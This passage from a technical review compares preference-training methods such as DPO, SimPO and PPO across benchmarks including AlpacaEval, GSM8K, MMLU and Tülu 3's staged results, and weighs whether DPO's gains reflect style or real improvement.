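Results on knowledge and mathematics were less encouraging. After Meng and colleagues released their Llama 3 models, users complained that the models did worse on MMLU and GSM8K. The researchers retrained the chat model with SimPO at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights:

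| Model | LC win rate | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, learning rate 0.000001 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B with DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B with SimPO (released) | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |

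The released Llama model had the highest LC win rate and by far the worst scores on the other two tests. Halving the learning rate lowered its AlpacaEval score by 9 points but raised its GSM8K score by almost 20. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would not have noticed the losses on the other tests. These losses were avoidable, since the model in the third row gained almost 19 points on AlpacaEval and lost hardly anything elsewhere. Even the best version of Gemma lost almost nothing, and the researchers could not explain why the two models differed.

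DPO had the same problem on Llama 3 8B Instruct. On the first Open LLM Leaderboard's tests, training on the pairs labelled by PairRM lowered the model's GSM8K score from 68.7 to 49.8, while MMLU stayed within 0.2 points and TruthfulQA rose by 7.4. That leaderboard's software cut off GSM8K answers at a colon, so if Meng and colleagues used the same version, part of the fall could come from how the model wrote its answers. The results in the table came from different software, and SimPO's largest fall there was just as large.

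### Data, algorithm and reward model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, asked how much each part of preference training contributes. They started every run from the same model, Tülu 2 13B after SFT, and scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. They ran DPO on 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately. They also ran PPO, the reinforcement-learning alternative, on five of those datasets, and both methods used the same labelled pairs.

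| Training | Factuality (MMLU) | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| DPO on Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| DPO on Intel's pairs, cleaned | 55.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| DPO on Nectar | 55.3 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
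| DPO on UltraFeedback | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |

The best DPO run starting from Tülu 2 gained 4.2 points on average, almost all of it in truthfulness and instruction following. No dataset changed the MMLU score by as much as a point. Intel's preference pairs, which hobbyists had used to tune many of the 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, added only 0.4 points. The hobbyists started from different models, but this result gives little reason to think that their models learned much from those pairs.

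Training on Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest average score. It improved instruction following by 6.5 points but cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. Human votes can therefore be a poor training target even where they are useful for checking a judge model.

The original UltraFeedback contained TruthfulQA questions, but Ivison and colleagues used a copy without them, according to the paper's appendix, and truthfulness still rose by 12.7 points. DPO on pairs from the question-and-answer site StackExchange raised it by 10.8 points, so DPO can evidently improve this score without training on the questions. Training on only the 811 pairs with TruthfulQA prompts lowered the score by 0.9 points, but 811 pairs may be too few to change a 13B model much. These results don't rule out that training on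 the questions raised the scores of the models flagged in 2023, because the leaderboard compared the probabilities of fixed answers, while Ivison and colleagues had classifiers grade answers that the model wrote.

PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, a small but statistically significant difference. It led by 2.9 points in coding and 1.3 in reasoning, but DPO led by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO's 2.3-point lead in safety comes entirely from the 2023 Arena votes, which lowered its safety score less than DPO's. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other.

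A larger reward model made little difference to PPO. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the average score from 62.2 to 62.8, mainly because GSM8K rose by 5 points. By comparison, the best and worst datasets for DPO were 9.5 points apart. That gap partly reflects one very unsuitable dataset, the Arena votes, but even without it, the choice of data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

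Later work on data supports the same conclusion. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) varied only the preference data in DPO training, and a small mixture selected by quality outperformed larger individual datasets. Guo and colleagues trained on the tenth of UltraFeedback's prompts with the highest preference variance, where a model's preferences between pairs of answers varied most. The resulting model scored higher than one trained on the full dataset, although they measured the improvement only with judge models.

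### Variants with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, gave DPO and seven variants the same search. For each method they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates. They trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on chat dialogues and then on UltraFeedback. These are the Arena-Hard scores for Llama 3.1 8B, each with a margin of error of about 2 points or less:

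| Method | Type of loss | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 2.6 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 20.9 |
| IPO | pairwise | 19.1 |
| DPO | pairwise | 19.0 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 17.3 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 15.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 15.1 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 13.5 |

DPO gained 16.4 points over SFT, and no variant beat DPO by more than 2.5 points. In Meng and colleagues' very similar Llama 3 Base set-up, SimPO led DPO by 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Equal tuning may not explain all of the change, because the base models differ slightly, but SimPO's advantage evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

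Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that after tuning, all methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their results support. SimPO and ORPO both scored higher than DPO in this table, though within the margins of error, and SimPO also had the highest Arena-Hard score on Mistral 7B.

The researchers think the important difference is between pairwise and pointwise losses. Adding 1 to both answers' rewards doesn't change a pairwise loss like DPO's, but it does change a pointwise loss, which pushes the chosen answer's reward up and the rejected answer's down separately. They suggest that pointwise training wastes some of a model's capacity on shifting all the rewards for a prompt together.

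On Llama 3.1 8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four, so if the type of loss made no difference, the chance of this split would be 1 in 70. The split was the same on Mistral 7B. On a 3B model, the groups overlapped. On an easier task, summarizing Reddit posts, seven of the eight methods had win rates between 90% and 93%.

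Changes in training procedure could matter more than the loss function. In another experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues split ORPO's single stage into SFT followed by preference training. Its LC win rate rose from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. DPO's lead of almost 9 points over the original ORPO therefore came from the separate SFT stage rather than from DPO's loss.

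All of those scores still came from GPT judges. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on GSM8K, a set of math problems with known answers. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct five times with each version, changing the random seed, which affects things such as the order of the training data. No other version was significantly better than the original DPO, which averaged 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%.

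Both results are weaker than they sound, because the study rules out large improvements over DPO but not moderate ones. Li made 19 comparisons and therefore used a strict significance threshold of 0.0026. ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but the difference missed that threshold, with a p-value of 0.013. DPO's runs varied so much that a variant like ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to reach significance.

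Li also kept the settings fixed instead of tuning each method. The listed value of $\beta$ is 0.1, while Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5 for SimPO. If Li used 0.1 for SimPO too, a difference of 0.2 in average log-probability per token would add only 0.02 to the margin, when the target is 0.5. The loss would then be nearly the same for pairs the model had learned and pairs it had not. With the same settings, SimPO came first at 7B, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO, so its failure at 1.5B is weak evidence about SimPO in general.

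All the training data came from GSM8K's training problems, and at 1.5B the main methods' GSM8K scores spanned 19 points. On MATH, the same models scored within 0.6 points of each other, and their averages on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's. A large gain on a test whose training set supplied the preference data may therefore be almost useless for predicting gains on other tests, even without contamination.

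*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a small comparison of DPO with its variants that uses neither a judge model nor mathematics. On two tasks of writing Amazon reviews, scored by overlap with real ones, IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO and were sometimes clearly worse. The researchers went back to standard DPO. Not everyone concluded from the earlier comparisons that the variants have no consistent advantage. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, still describes SimPO in its background section as significantly better than DPO and other variants.

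### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3*, released in November 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI, shows what DPO adds in a large open project that took precautions against contamination and selection. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published their data, their code and the model from each stage of training. They started with Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then length-normalized DPO, then reinforcement learning that rewards an answer only if a program can verify it.

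The Tülu 3 team removed training data that overlapped with their tests. They divided the tests into a development set, which guided their choices, and an unseen set, whose scores they did not look at until the models were finished. MMLU, for example, was in the development set and MMLU-Pro in the unseen set. They also wrote a new version of IFEval with different constraints, to find out whether a model had learned to follow precise instructions in general or only the kinds that IFEval tests. These steps help measure how far a team has fitted its decisions to particular benchmarks, which hardly any earlier DPO project had tried to do.

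These are the development scores of the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, after each stage:

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, LC win rate | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 93.3 | 93.9 | 92.9 |
| BBH | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.6 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
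| PopQA (factual recall) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| Average | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |

DPO raised the average by 2.1 points, but AlpacaEval accounted for about nine tenths of that. On the other nine tests, the average gain was about a quarter of a point. Losses on MATH and safety nearly cancelled out gains of 2 to 3 points on IFEval and MMLU. Several of these scores were already above 90 after SFT and had little room to improve, but MATH and PopQA had plenty.

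The gains may be slightly inflated because the team consulted these tests during development. Even so, an LC gain of 19 points on a model this large is hard to attribute to answer length or leaked questions. It is still unclear how much of that gain people would notice or want.

### How papers report gains

The best papers now report more than a single raw win rate. Meng and colleagues gave raw and LC win rates, answer lengths and standard deviations. Gorbatovski and colleagues also averaged each method's three best settings to check that one lucky run had not decided the result. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of choosing data for DPO during training, reports means and variances over several seeds and releases its settings and the exact prompts for its judge models.

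The error usually reported with an AlpacaEval score covers only the choice of instructions, not the variation between training runs with different seeds. In Li's experiments, the standard deviation between DPO runs was 0.6 points in one set-up and 2.0 in another, so a 2-point lead from a single run can easily be luck. Even repeated runs can be unreliable. Li found that a software fault had made runs with different seeds identical, and had to repeat the main comparisons after fixing it.

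Some papers, however, still rely on judge models alone, and few follow Lambert and colleagues in keeping a set of tests unseen until the end.

### Mostly style, or a smaller real gain

One possible reading of these results is that DPO mainly teaches style. Its largest gains are on benchmarks scored by judge models, while MMLU scores rarely change by more than a point or two and mathematics scores often fall. Ivison and colleagues, who otherwise favour preference training, describe preference training as most useful for chat abilities and stylistic features and weak at teaching facts. They also found that with longer PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while IFEval and GSM8K scores fell. LC win rates can't show whether this reading is right, because they correct for length but not for tone or formatting.

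The opposing view is that DPO still produces a real, though smaller, improvement when length and data are controlled. DPO raised length-controlled win rates by 14 points on a model whose answers did not get longer. It improved truthfulness without training on TruthfulQA's questions. It also raised Tülu 3's score on IFEval, where a program checks the answers and an attractive style does not raise the score. On this view, a flat MMLU score is a poor objection because preference training was never meant to add much knowledge, and a model that answers more directly is a better assistant even if it knows the same facts.

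The second view fits the evidence better if "smaller" is read as "much smaller". Gains on tests without a judge were usually a few points and depended heavily on the data, and careless settings could erase them. Gains on judged tests were several times larger, but nobody has established how much of that gain reflects usefulness. Gemma's rise of 11 places in Chatbot Arena suggests that some of it does, but that is one model trained with SimPO, and Arena voters also tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. A better test would enter the same model in the Arena before and after DPO and compare the two ratings with style control.
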